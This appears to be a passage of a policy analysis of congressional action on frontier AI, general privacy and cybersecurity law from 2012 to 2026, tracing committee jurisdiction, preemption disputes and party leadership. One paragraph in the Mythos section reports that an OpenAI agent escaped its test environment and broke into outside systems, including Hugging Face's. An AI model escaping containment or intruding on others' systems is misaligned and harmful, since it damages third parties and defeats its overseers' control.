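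In the House, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed an AI task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in February 2024, with Obernolte as chair and Lieu as co-chair. Its December 2024 report had more than 250 pages and 89 recommendations. It advised Congress to move step by step and to let existing agencies oversee AI in the industries they already knew. The task force could not report bills, but several of its members have kept working on AI, and some of them have sponsored nearly every serious House proposal since.

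The safety-institute bills that Senate Commerce and House Science had approved lapsed when Congress adjourned. By then the 2024 election had changed what a frontier AI bill would need to pass.

### The change of mood in 2025

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Three days later he ordered agencies to remove barriers to AI development. At a Paris summit in February, Vice President JD Vance warned against "excessive regulation". The *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), by the lobbying firm BGR Group, describes a shift from oversight to deregulation and innovation.

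Industry's message to Congress changed as well. Altman, who had asked for licensing in 2023, told the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American competitiveness. Stanford HAI finds that industry's share of the witnesses also rose, from 13% in the Congress of 2017–18 to 37% in the current one, while the share of government witnesses fell from 35% to 10%.

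None of this reduced the number of bills or hearings. BGR Group reported in October 2025 that almost every committee was holding hearings and introducing legislation on AI. But the content shifted, and Ted Cruz, the new chair of Senate Commerce, introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal rules. The Congressional Research Service notes that much of the legislation proposed in the 118th and 119th Congresses favored voluntary guidelines, so the preference for light rules was not new in 2025.

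### What did become law

The clearest success was the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent, and the House passed it 409 to 2.

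Several things helped the bill pass. Cruz sponsored it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and chaired the Senate committee that handled it. In the House, it went through Energy and Commerce. First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it, and teenagers whose classmates had made fake nude images of them told lawmakers their stories. Large platforms such as Meta supported it, and it did not require Congress to decide whether states could regulate AI. Some civil liberties groups warned that the 48-hour rule would lead platforms to take down lawful material, but few members wanted to vote against the bill for that reason.

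The act addresses one harm, and most of it would apply to images made without AI. Its passage is therefore weak evidence of whether Congress would impose duties on developers of frontier models. The worst effects of those models are still mostly forecasts, so there are no victims of them to testify.

Defense bills have been the other reliable route for AI legislation. The National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, became law as part of the defense authorization for fiscal 2021. The authorization for fiscal 2026 included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The House passed its version for fiscal 2027 by 216 to 212 in July 2026. It would create a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents, with protection for whistleblowers, and direct the Pentagon to preserve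 human command responsibility over the use of force.

These provisions got through because they were in a must-pass bill and fell within the Armed Services committees' jurisdiction. They also bind the Pentagon, which Congress already funds and supervises, and leave private developers mostly alone. Congress can likewise fund model testing without requiring any company to submit a model. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that a funding package Congress considered that month allowed up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models.

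### The fight over state laws

States passed AI laws while Congress held hearings. Stanford HAI counted fewer than ten state AI laws enacted in 2020 and 150 in 2025. Technology companies complained that they would have to follow fifty sets of rules and asked for a federal law that would preempt, or displace, state laws on the same subject.

House Republicans tried to block state AI laws before writing federal rules to replace them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget reconciliation bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Reconciliation bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but their provisions must affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike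 the provision, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted to strike once they had lost. Even so, preemption without federal standards could not win a majority on the one kind of bill that avoids the 60-vote requirement. Republican senators such as Hawley and Blackburn, governors of both parties and child-safety groups had all objected to it. Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) describes a run of new bills after the vote, including Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act.

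Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the defense authorization that autumn but gave up in early December. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that kept them. It exempted state laws on child safety and a few other subjects. Critics in both parties questioned its legal basis. A president cannot ordinarily override state law by executive order, and this one directed officials to draft a recommendation for Congress.

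California already had a frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It defines catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, about a week after Trump's order, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The order may have discouraged some states, but Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) finds no dramatic fall in the number of AI laws, and counts 29 states that enacted at least one in the first half of the year.

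Three proposals from the first half of 2026 show how much even supporters of a national AI law disagreed. On March 18, Blackburn released a draft that went further on developers' liability than the White House wanted and would repeal Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what users post. On March 20, the White House published its own four-page framework of 27 recommendations. The framework was non-binding, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* points out, and its central request was that Congress preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens". House Democrats responded with a bill against any moratorium on state AI laws.

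The third was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4. It would require transparency and outside audits from frontier developers and, in exchange, freeze state laws on AI development for three years (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The 2025 moratorium had offered no such exchange. The draft still drew objections from industry, civil society and labor groups (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). The House Democrats' own commission on AI also rejected it, saying that it "does not meet the enormity" of the moment.

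In July the same six sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which focuses on the most capable models and leaves out much of the draft's material on the workforce, education and research. No federal framework had left committee in either chamber by August 15, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026).

### Mythos Preview and the June 2026 executive order

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, saying the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It would instead give access to selected organizations so that they could repair their systems first. The research group Epoch AI later judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them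 was unclear.

The jump, whatever its exact size, changed the argument in Washington. A leading developer had told the government that its own product was dangerous. In *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal*, written for the Lexington Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, Steidler (2026) called the episode essential to understanding why the country needed legislation. Mythos resembled a focusing event, a sudden and widely known harm that pushes a problem up the agenda, but the harm had not happened.

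The White House acted first, on June 2, when Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and national security. The order called for standards under which companies could voluntarily let the government review new models before release. It also required a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers, and the Treasury began running one in July under the name "Gold Eagle". In June the Commerce Department also imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them around the end of the month after talks with the company. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved partners for about two weeks while CAISI ran tests.

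Lau and colleagues show how improvised this was. A White House official said the government had given OpenAI no "green light", because companies took part voluntarily and needed no permission. CAISI's director left after three months. By the end of July the administration had shared draft standards with the companies but not published them, and officials were reportedly considering an independent regulator modeled on the body that oversees stockbrokers.

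In July, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It was a small-scale example of the kind of incident people had feared from Mythos. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. Within days, Mark Warner introduced a Senate bill on testing models before deployment, and Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced their kill-switch bill in the House. Those bills were Congress's main legislative response by August. The president had issued an order in response to Mythos after eight weeks, but after four months Congress had not moved a frontier framework out of committee.

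This comparison somewhat overstates the executive's effectiveness. A president can issue an executive order without Congress, but the next president can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's. The export controls, the only binding part of the response, relied on powers Congress had already granted.

### Why no frontier law passed

Divided committees explain some of this record, mainly the fate of the broadest bills. Lieu's bill needed seven House committees, and the 2024 roadmap spread its requests across many more. But most AI bills go to one committee, and Saxena counts 11 that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 without reaching the floor, which suggests another obstacle after the committee stage. The Take It Down Act shows that two committees could finish an AI bill within months when their chairs wanted to. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that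 would handle much of their bill, but they could not schedule its markup because neither has a leadership role on the full committee, as IAPP's *A view from DC* notes.

Preemption is a better explanation for 2025 and 2026. Knapp (2026), an advocate at the Alliance for Secure AI, argues in the opinion piece *Congress needs an AI framework now* that the dispute over preemption could sink frontier rules that would otherwise attract wide support, and recommends dropping it from the bill. But preemption is also what the industry and the White House most want from Congress. A frontier bill without it would lose fewer Democrats but would give Republican leaders and AI companies less reason to help. Preemption also does not easily explain 2023 and 2024, when the subject had not yet split the parties and the frontier proposals of Hawley, Blumenthal and Romney still did not advance.

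Schumer's experience complicates the explanation based on party leadership. As Senate majority leader, he controlled the floor and spent most of a year on AI, and no frontier law followed. However, he spent that effort on consensus and research money, never put a binding frontier bill on the floor, and faced a Republican House. The Sentinel reported that in 2026 leaders of both parties gave the Obernolte-Trahan draft "chilly responses" and said they wanted something more robust than a piecemeal approach. By mid-August they had produced no alternative, and other business was already filling the calendar. Of the four explanations, party leadership fits the evidence best because it accounts for the 11 waiting bills, the speed of the Take It Down Act, and the House's passage of a moratorium that its leaders had put in a bill they badly wanted.

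The view that existing law is enough helps explain why leaders held back. The House task force favored relying on current regulators, and so does the White House framework, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). This view is reasonable for many uses of AI, since a biased hiring tool or a fraudulent chatbot already breaks laws that agencies enforce. It is much weaker for frontier models. No federal statute required OpenAI to accept testing in June or to explain the Hugging Face intrusion in July, and the administration's order sought a review process because existing law did not provide one. A lawmaker can still prefer voluntary review because a statute would be slow and soon out of date. That argument depends on companies continuing to cooperate, including those that have not yet had a reason to refuse.

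## Privacy: narrow laws after scandals, no general law

As of July 2026, the United States had no comprehensive privacy law for the whole economy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Data Privacy in the 119th Congress* (2026). The Privacy Act of 1974 sets general rules for the records that federal agencies keep about people. Separate federal laws cover how private companies handle data on bank accounts, health, video rentals and a few other subjects. By mid-2026, about two dozen states had filled much of the gap with general privacy laws of their own.

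### What triggered the narrow laws

| Law | What it covers | Trigger | Main committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Act (1974) | Federal agencies' records on individuals | Watergate | Government Operations, both chambers |
| Video Privacy Protection Act (1988) | Video rental records | Publication of a Supreme Court nominee's rentals | Judiciary, both chambers |
| Driver's Privacy Protection Act (1994) | State motor vehicle records | Murder of an actress | Judiciary, both chambers |
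| Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (1998) | Data that websites collect from children under 13 | A Federal Trade Commission survey | Senate Commerce |
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (1999) | Financial institutions' customer data | Banks' demand for permission to merge | Banking, both chambers; House Commerce |

The 1974 law began as the first attempt at a general privacy law. Watergate had exposed attempts by the Nixon White House to get tax information on its opponents. Sam Ervin, the North Carolina Democrat who led the Senate's Watergate inquiry, introduced a bill that covered state governments and private organizations as well as federal agencies, with a federal board to oversee them all. Ervin chaired the two panels with the best claim to the subject, Government Operations and the Judiciary subcommittee on constitutional rights, so they held joint hearings. Business groups and the Ford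 administration objected, and even with one senator chairing both panels, Congress limited the law to federal agencies. It also replaced the board with a temporary commission, which in 1977 recommended separate rules for each industry.

The next two laws covered much narrower subjects. In September 1987 the *Washington City Paper* printed a list of 146 videos that the household of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, had rented. The titles were unremarkable, but lawmakers in both parties were alarmed by how easily the newspaper had obtained them, and President Reagan signed a law protecting video rental records 14 months later. The bill originally protected library records too, but senators dropped that part because they could not settle how it would affect law enforcement.

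In 1989 a stalker murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her home in Los Angeles. A private investigator had obtained her address from California's motor vehicle department. Congress took five years to respond, and the driver records law passed only as part of the 1994 crime bill, after Senator Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, attached it.

The children's law followed a government report rather than a single scandal. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, reported that 89% of the 212 children's websites it had checked collected personal information, and that fewer than one in ten gave parents any control. Senator Richard Bryan, a Nevada Democrat on the Commerce Committee, introduced a bill in July, and it became law in late October as part of a must-pass spending bill.

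Each of the first four laws fell mostly within the reach of one committee per chamber, as the turf explanation predicts. But their narrow scope also limited the number of opponents. Video stores had little reason to fight for the right to disclose rentals, whereas a general law would have affected every industry that trades in personal data. Since all four laws had both advantages, they don't show which one mattered more.

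The 1999 banking law is more informative because it passed even though two House committees, Banking and Commerce, shared jurisdiction over it. Banks, insurers and brokers badly wanted its main provisions, which let them merge, and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Commerce Committee, used the bill to push for privacy rules. The final law included a weaker version, which requires financial institutions to tell customers how they share data and to keep that data secure, and allows states to set stricter rules. Four agencies share the power to write the law's privacy rule, so enforcement is also divided.

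In 1996 Congress gave itself three years to pass a health privacy law and told the health department to write rules if it failed. Bills stalled over whether patients could sue and whether federal rules would displace stricter state ones, and Congress missed the deadline. The department issued its rules in December 2000, creating national protections even though lawmakers had never settled their disagreement.

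Later scandals affected far more people and produced less legislation. In 2017 hackers stole the data of about 147 million people from Equifax, a credit bureau. Congress responded in 2018 with a small provision in a banking bill that made credit freezes free. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. The Senate Judiciary and Commerce committees jointly questioned Mark Zuckerberg the next month, but no federal privacy law followed. California passed its own privacy law that June, after a real estate developer had collected enough signatures to put a privacy measure on the ballot and agreed to withdraw it if the legislature acted.

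### The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022

California's privacy law gave businesses a reason to want a national one. Two disputes have dominated the negotiations since. Republicans and most companies want a single federal standard that preempts state laws, while Democrats and privacy groups want a private right of action, which would let individuals sue companies that break the law instead of relying on government enforcement.

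The American Data Privacy and Protection Act traded one for the other. In the Brookings Institution commentary *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, Kerry (2026) writes that the leaders of both parties on the House and Senate commerce committees began the talks together. Three of the four agreed: Frank Pallone, the New Jersey Democrat who chaired House Energy and Commerce; Cathy McMorris Rodgers of Washington, its senior Republican; and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the senior Republican on Senate Commerce. Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired Senate Commerce, did not.

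According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the bill would let companies collect and use only the data reasonably necessary to provide what a customer had asked for or to serve one of 17 permitted purposes. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law. Individuals could also sue, starting two years after enactment, if they first notified the FTC or their state's attorney general. In return, the bill would override the general privacy laws that five states then had. It would leave in place 16 categories of state law and a few named statutes, including an Illinois law on fingerprints and other biometric data.

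Disputes over committee jurisdiction played almost no part in the bill's fate in the House. Plural Policy's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), a record of the bill's progress, shows that it went to Energy and Commerce alone. This was partly because of careful drafting, which treated companies that complied with the existing financial and health privacy laws as complying with the matching parts of the new one. The committee approved the bill 53–2 on July 20, 2022, a month after its introduction.

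The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022) shows that the only two opponents were Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, both California Democrats. The committee's five other California Democrats voted yes. But House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a Californian, decided whether the bill reached the floor. In early September she announced that she would not hold a vote on it as written because it did not guarantee the same protections as California's laws.

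Pelosi was responding to an organized campaign. In a letter to her, *H.R. 8152, The American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), Californians for Consumer Privacy warned that the bill would eliminate rights that almost 9.4 million Californians had voted for in 2020. The group wanted a federal floor that states could exceed, as did California's attorney general and nine other attorneys general. But in EPIC's *Move H.R. 8152, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), 48 civil rights, privacy and consumer groups urged Pelosi to hold a vote.

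Loosening the preemption clause would have lost the bill support elsewhere. Duball reports in *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act* that two Republicans on the committee, Fred Upton and Billy Long, had said they would reconsider their votes if the clause changed. McMorris Rodgers called preemption essential and objected to California setting the rules for other states. Kirk Nahra, a privacy lawyer, suggested barring stricter state laws for five or ten years and then letting states go further, similar to the three-year freeze in the 2026 Obernolte-Trahan draft on AI. The House did not take up that idea. The committee filed its report on December 30, four days before the Congress ended.

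Kerry thinks the bill might have passed if Pelosi had allowed a vote, and reports that some influential California members were willing to defy her. The committee vote makes that plausible. The Senate was a harder obstacle. Cantwell said the bill had "major enforcement holes," and without her support it was unlikely to get through her committee. She had her own privacy bill, so rivalry over credit may have influenced her. But her objections were consistent with her own bill, which would have let people sue without a two-year delay and would have preempted only weaker state laws.

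### The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024

By 2024 Republicans controlled the House, and McMorris Rodgers chaired Energy and Commerce. In April she and Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the lead committee in the Senate, announced a joint bill, the American Privacy Rights Act. If committee rivalry had been the main obstacle, this bill should have done better than the last one.

The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 did worse than the 2022 bill. A subcommittee approved it on May 23, and the full committee scheduled a markup for June 27. Before the markup, McMorris Rodgers removed a section that barred companies from using personal data to discriminate, because some Republicans objected to it. A similar section had helped unite the 48 groups behind the 2022 bill, and many groups withdrew their support after the removal. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on Senate Commerce, opposed letting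 individuals sue. Kerry also cites reports that Speaker Mike Johnson and the majority leader, Steve Scalise, warned McMorris Rodgers not to hold the markup. She canceled it shortly before it was due to start, and the bill went no further.

In both years a few people stopped a bill for different reasons. Pelosi objected to preemption, Cantwell to weak enforcement, and Cruz to private lawsuits. A concession to any of them would have lost votes elsewhere. Party leaders made the final decision in the House both times, but the disputes were between parties and states rather than between committees.

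### The Republican drafts of 2025 and 2026

Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, took over Energy and Commerce in 2025 and stopped looking for a bipartisan text. In February he formed a working group of Republicans, led by John Joyce of Pennsylvania. Its bill, the SECURE Data Act, appeared in April 2026. The bill would let people see, correct and delete their data, and opt out of its sale and of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent to process sensitive information such as health data.

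The bill gives Republicans what they wanted on both disputes. Individuals could not sue, and the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the law only after giving a company 45 days to fix a violation. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero, in *SECURE Data Act*, note that the bill would override any state rule that "relates to" its provisions, which could include data broker registries and some sectoral laws as well as general ones. According to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026), Pallone said at a June hearing that the clause would invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls and children's safety online. Two Republicans also had doubts. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get consent before sharing data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon questioned how much consent means when people click "yes" without reading.

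Guthrie and Joyce had both voted for the 2022 bill, which included a right to sue. Guthrie told reporters that comparing the two bills was "apples and oranges," because McMorris Rodgers, as chair, had needed a bill that a Democratic Senate and president would accept. That explains the change, but the new bill would still need Democratic votes in the Senate, where Republicans hold fewer than 60 seats. As of May, it had no Democratic cosponsors and no Senate companion bill, according to Roll Call's *GOP data privacy bill tries again to set national standard* (2026).

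Committee turf shaped this attempt more than the earlier two. House Republicans split the subject between two bills. The *GUARD Financial Data Act*, which would update the 1999 banking law's privacy rules, went to Financial Services alone. The SECURE Data Act went to Energy and Commerce and also to Judiciary. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers push national data privacy rules amid state preemption concerns* reports that the sponsors designed the bills to avoid overlap, with the broader one exempting data that the financial law already covers. Unlike the committees in the database dispute de Figueiredo describes, these committees agreed on a boundary before introducing anything. Congress would therefore have to pass both bills to get a single national standard.

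A tidy division did not bring the general bill much closer to passage. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) listed no formal action between the bill's referral in April and the end of August, apart from the introduction of its text. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless it passes them first. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, so Republicans have some reason to settle for less before January. Kerry raised that possibility in April but noted that similar incentives had not worked in earlier election years. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), expects a wave of new bills and hearings in the next Congress, according to Newsroom America's *EPIC Vows to Be "Your Voice in the Room"* (2026). President Trump could still veto any general bill.

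Children's privacy has moved further than general privacy, though not smoothly. An Energy and Commerce subcommittee voted 14–10 to advance an update to the 1998 law that would also protect teenagers (Congress Docket, *Full Committee Markup of Nine Bills*, 2026). In June Guthrie and senior Democrats agreed on changes to a children's internet safety bill. The deal included provisions on privacy and data brokers and addressed Democrats' concerns about state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill*, 2026). In September a subcommittee approved a Republican bill on parental consent for social media (Roll Call, *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate*, 2026). If Congress passes another privacy law soon, it will probably be a narrow one again.

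### Why state laws have not forced Congress to act

Congress has not passed a general privacy law in the eight years since California did, while many other states have. One state had such a law in 2018, five did when the 2022 bill came up, and 24 did by June 2026, according to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog. Other counts differ by one or two, mainly because some leave out Florida, whose law applies mostly to very large companies. Companies often predict that a growing patchwork of state laws will force Congress to pass a national one, and supporters of preempting state AI laws now make the same argument. This prediction has not come true for privacy so far, but on food labeling, a single Vermont law pushed Congress to act in 2016.

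State laws led companies to ask for a federal one. *Waiting for a Better Congress on Data Privacy Won't Work* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, describes a cycle in which each Congress introduces a bill, fails to compromise and starts again. Joyce told reporters that companies complain of "playing whack-a-mole" with state legislatures. That pressure helps explain why serious bills appeared in three successive Congresses. But it has been weaker than one would expect from the number of states with privacy laws, because most of the laws are alike. Kerry, citing an analysis by Jordan Francis of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, says that every state privacy law except California's follows a template first written for a bill in Washington State. A company that complies with one of these laws has already done most of the work needed to comply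 with the next.

Most companies may also prefer the patchwork of state laws to the kind of federal law that could pass. Nearly all the state laws leave enforcement to attorneys general, while a bipartisan federal law would probably include some right for individuals to sue, since Democrats have insisted on one. Companies very much want federal preemption, but a company that fears class actions could reasonably choose 24 similar state laws over a federal law with that right.

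Delay has made the 2022 bargain harder to repeat, because state laws create people with a stake in keeping them. In 2022 most of the opposition to preemption came from California. Kerry argues that with many more state laws at risk, more legislators and state officials will resist a federal law that weakens their residents' protections. Maryland, for example, bans the sale of sensitive data, and the SECURE Data Act would lift that ban.

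Supporters of the House bill are more hopeful about the same record. The Washington Examiner's *It's time to pass the SECURE Data Act*, an opinion piece presenting the US Chamber of Commerce's case, points out that similar state laws won nearly 1,500 Republican votes and more than 1,100 Democratic ones. Those votes show that both parties can accept the rules themselves, but they are weaker evidence of support for preemption, because a Democrat who votes for a modest privacy law in Kentucky does not weaken protections for people in California or Maryland.

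For frontier AI, the privacy record suggests that more state laws will lead to more federal bills, but that those bills will still depend on an agreement about what states give up. The best time to reach one may be early, while few states have laws to defend. California, New York and Illinois had frontier AI laws by the summer of 2026. Because these laws are similar, developers could find them easier to accept than a federal law with stricter duties.

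## Cybersecurity: a failed general bill, then laws passed in pieces

None of the general privacy bills went to more than two House committees. By contrast, about eighty congressional committees and subcommittees claim some part of cybersecurity, according to *The 5×5—Cybersecurity and the 117th Congress* (Handler, 2020), a set of expert interviews from the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank. Cybersecurity is therefore a harder test of the turf explanation than privacy, yet Congress has passed several cybersecurity laws. Most of them protect companies from lawsuits or reorganize the government, and the one broad attempt to make private companies secure their systems failed.

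### The committees with a claim

No committee is clearly in charge of cybersecurity. *Rebooting Congressional Cybersecurity Oversight* (2020), by Carrie Cordero and David Thaw for the defense policy think tank CNAS, describes a division along historical lines. The Judiciary committees deal with surveillance and cybercrime, the Armed Services committees with military hacking, and the Intelligence committees with foreign interference in elections. The Homeland Security committees oversee the department that protects civilian federal networks. Other committees oversee the regulators of banks, hospitals, power companies and airlines, and so have a say in how those industries protect themselves. The paper counts at least 56 cybersecurity hearings in 2017 and 2018, held by 15 or 17 committees (its total and its breakdown by chamber differ).

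Lewallen (2021), in *Emerging technologies and problem definition uncertainty*, explains that as new technology exposed more kinds of assets to attack, more committees and agencies could claim jurisdiction over cybersecurity. For example, internet-connected infusion pumps give health committees a reason to hold hearings on hacking, and internet-connected cars give transportation committees one.

Lewallen finds that Congress, unsure what kind of problem it faced, relied heavily on witnesses from federal agencies and focused on how existing regulations could apply. Lewallen concludes that divided authority can produce piecemeal responses and a reliance on existing frameworks, which benefits the regulated industries. AI hearings differ in that industry now supplies far more witnesses than government does, so members are learning about AI more from the companies they might regulate than from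 regulators.

Nick Leiserson, a former House aide, called committee jurisdiction over cybersecurity "a complete mess" in *Congressional Cyber Priorities* (2025), a podcast from the Homeland Security and Defense Forum (HSDF). He and the member he worked for wrote to the House Rules Committee every year asking it to fix the problem.

### The Cybersecurity Act of 2012

The broadest attempt began in 2010, when the Senate Commerce and Homeland Security committees each approved a wide-ranging cybersecurity bill. The majority leader, Harry Reid, a Nevada Democrat, pressed for a single bill. In February 2012 the two committees' chairs, Jay Rockefeller and Joe Lieberman, introduced the Cybersecurity Act of 2012 with Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, and Susan Collins, the senior Republican on Homeland Security.

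The bill would have directed the Department of Homeland Security to identify the private systems, such as power grids and pipelines, whose failure could cause mass casualties or severe economic damage. Their owners would then have had to meet the department's security requirements.

Reid used Rule XIV to put the bill directly on the Senate calendar, without a markup. John McCain, the senior Republican on Armed Services, objected that no committee had voted on it. In March he and the senior Republicans on Commerce, Intelligence, Judiciary and Energy introduced a rival bill, the SECURE IT Act, which dealt mainly with voluntary sharing of information about threats. Skipping the committees had given these five a grievance about procedure, but, like the Democratic chairs, they had agreed on one text across committees. The main division was between the parties, over whether the government should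 regulate private infrastructure.

The sponsors tried to meet that objection in July. Their revised bill made the standards voluntary and offered companies that adopted them protection from punitive damages. But it also let existing regulators make the standards mandatory in their own industries, and the US Chamber of Commerce and most Republicans regarded that as a way to impose regulation. The parties also could not agree on which amendments to consider. On August 2, 2012, the Senate vote to end debate was 52 to 46, short of the 60 votes required. A second attempt on November 14 failed by 51 to 47.

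The bill had strong support from the executive branch. President Obama wrote a newspaper article in favor of it, and General Keith Alexander, who led the National Security Agency, urged senators to pass it. A month before the second vote, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta warned publicly of a "cyber Pearl Harbor." These were forecasts of a disaster that had not happened in the United States, and they changed few votes. Supporters of frontier AI legislation are in a similar position, except that some of the companies they want to regulate agree with their forecasts.

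In February 2013 Obama acted without Congress, issuing an executive order that told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write a voluntary security framework with industry. The institute published it a year later, and companies adopted it widely. But a president could not make it binding on industries where no regulator already had the power to require it.

### Information sharing in 2015

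The part of the 2012 legislation that survived was information sharing, which both parties' bills had included. Companies said that fear of lawsuits and antitrust cases kept them from telling the government, or one another, about attacks. The House passed bills in 2012 and 2013 to protect companies that shared this information, but the White House threatened to veto them over privacy and the Senate took up neither.

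Committee rivalry did appear in 2015, but it didn't stop the legislation. The House Intelligence and Homeland Security committees each wrote an information-sharing bill. The House passed the Intelligence bill on April 22 by 307 to 116 and the Homeland Security bill the next day by 355 to 63, then combined them. The Senate Intelligence Committee had approved its own bill in March by 14 to 1. The committees disagreed about where companies should send their information, which was partly a question of which committee would oversee the program. The final law made the Department of Homeland Security the main recipient and barred the president from giving that role to the Defense Department.

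In June the government disclosed that hackers had broken into the Office of Personnel Management, the federal civil service agency. They had taken records on about 22 million people, including the background checks of people with security clearances. Within days, Senate Republican leaders tried to add their bill to the annual defense authorization, but the motion to end debate failed by 56 to 40, largely because Democrats objected to passing the bill that way. The Senate passed it separately in October by 74 to 21. Negotiators merged the House and Senate texts, and party leaders put the result into the government funding bill that Obama signed on December 18.

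The theft probably sped up Senate action, but it is a weak explanation for the law. The House had already voted, and the law would have done little to prevent the theft, which hackers carried out with a contractor's stolen login against an agency with poor security. Industry demand is a better explanation because it predated the theft and shaped the text. CNAS attributes the private sector's support largely to the liability shield.

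The law, called the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, is the first part of the Cybersecurity Act of 2015. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes a voluntary system in which companies may share threat information with the government and each other. Companies that follow the law's procedures, which include removing personal information unrelated to the threat, are protected from lawsuits. Congress set the law to expire on September 30, 2025.

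CNAS judged in 2020 that information sharing had not substantially changed companies' defenses and had probably received more attention than it deserved. It also acknowledged that nobody could measure the effect well, partly because companies did not have to report significant breaches to the federal government.

### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. Its 14 members were four sitting lawmakers, four senior executive officials and six outside experts. Senator Angus King, a Maine independent, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, led it.

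The commission's report of March 2020 made more than 80 recommendations. Unlike an ordinary advisory panel, the commission also had its staff write legislative text for more than 50 of them, so that a committee could put a proposal straight into a bill. The lawmakers on the commission sat on committees that could use the text. King served on both Armed Services and Intelligence, and Representative Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat, chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee that handled military cyber policy. Their committee seats gave them access to a must-pass bill every year.

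That bill covered much more than the military. The Senate Armed Services Committee put 11 of the recommendations into its version of the defense authorization for fiscal 2021. On the floor, senators added several more that fell outside the committee's jurisdiction. The House Oversight Committee held a hearing in July 2020 because it had jurisdiction over some of the proposals. The final act included about 25 of the commission's recommendations. It created a National Cyber Director in the White House and strengthened the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress had set up within Homeland Security in 2018. President Trump vetoed the act for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

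The AI efforts of 2023 and 2024 lacked most of this. Chuck Schumer's forums and the House AI task force also had lawmakers in charge, but they produced recommendations without bill text, and no committee chair had agreed in advance to carry them. A commission on frontier AI could copy the Solarium method at little cost, but it would probably have the same difficulty getting rules for companies passed. The Solarium proposals that passed mostly reorganized the government or gave it money and powers, while proposals to bind companies did worse. In 2022 the House added to its defense bill Langevin's version of a commission proposal to put extra security duties on the most important infrastructure companies. Industry groups objected, and negotiators dropped it.

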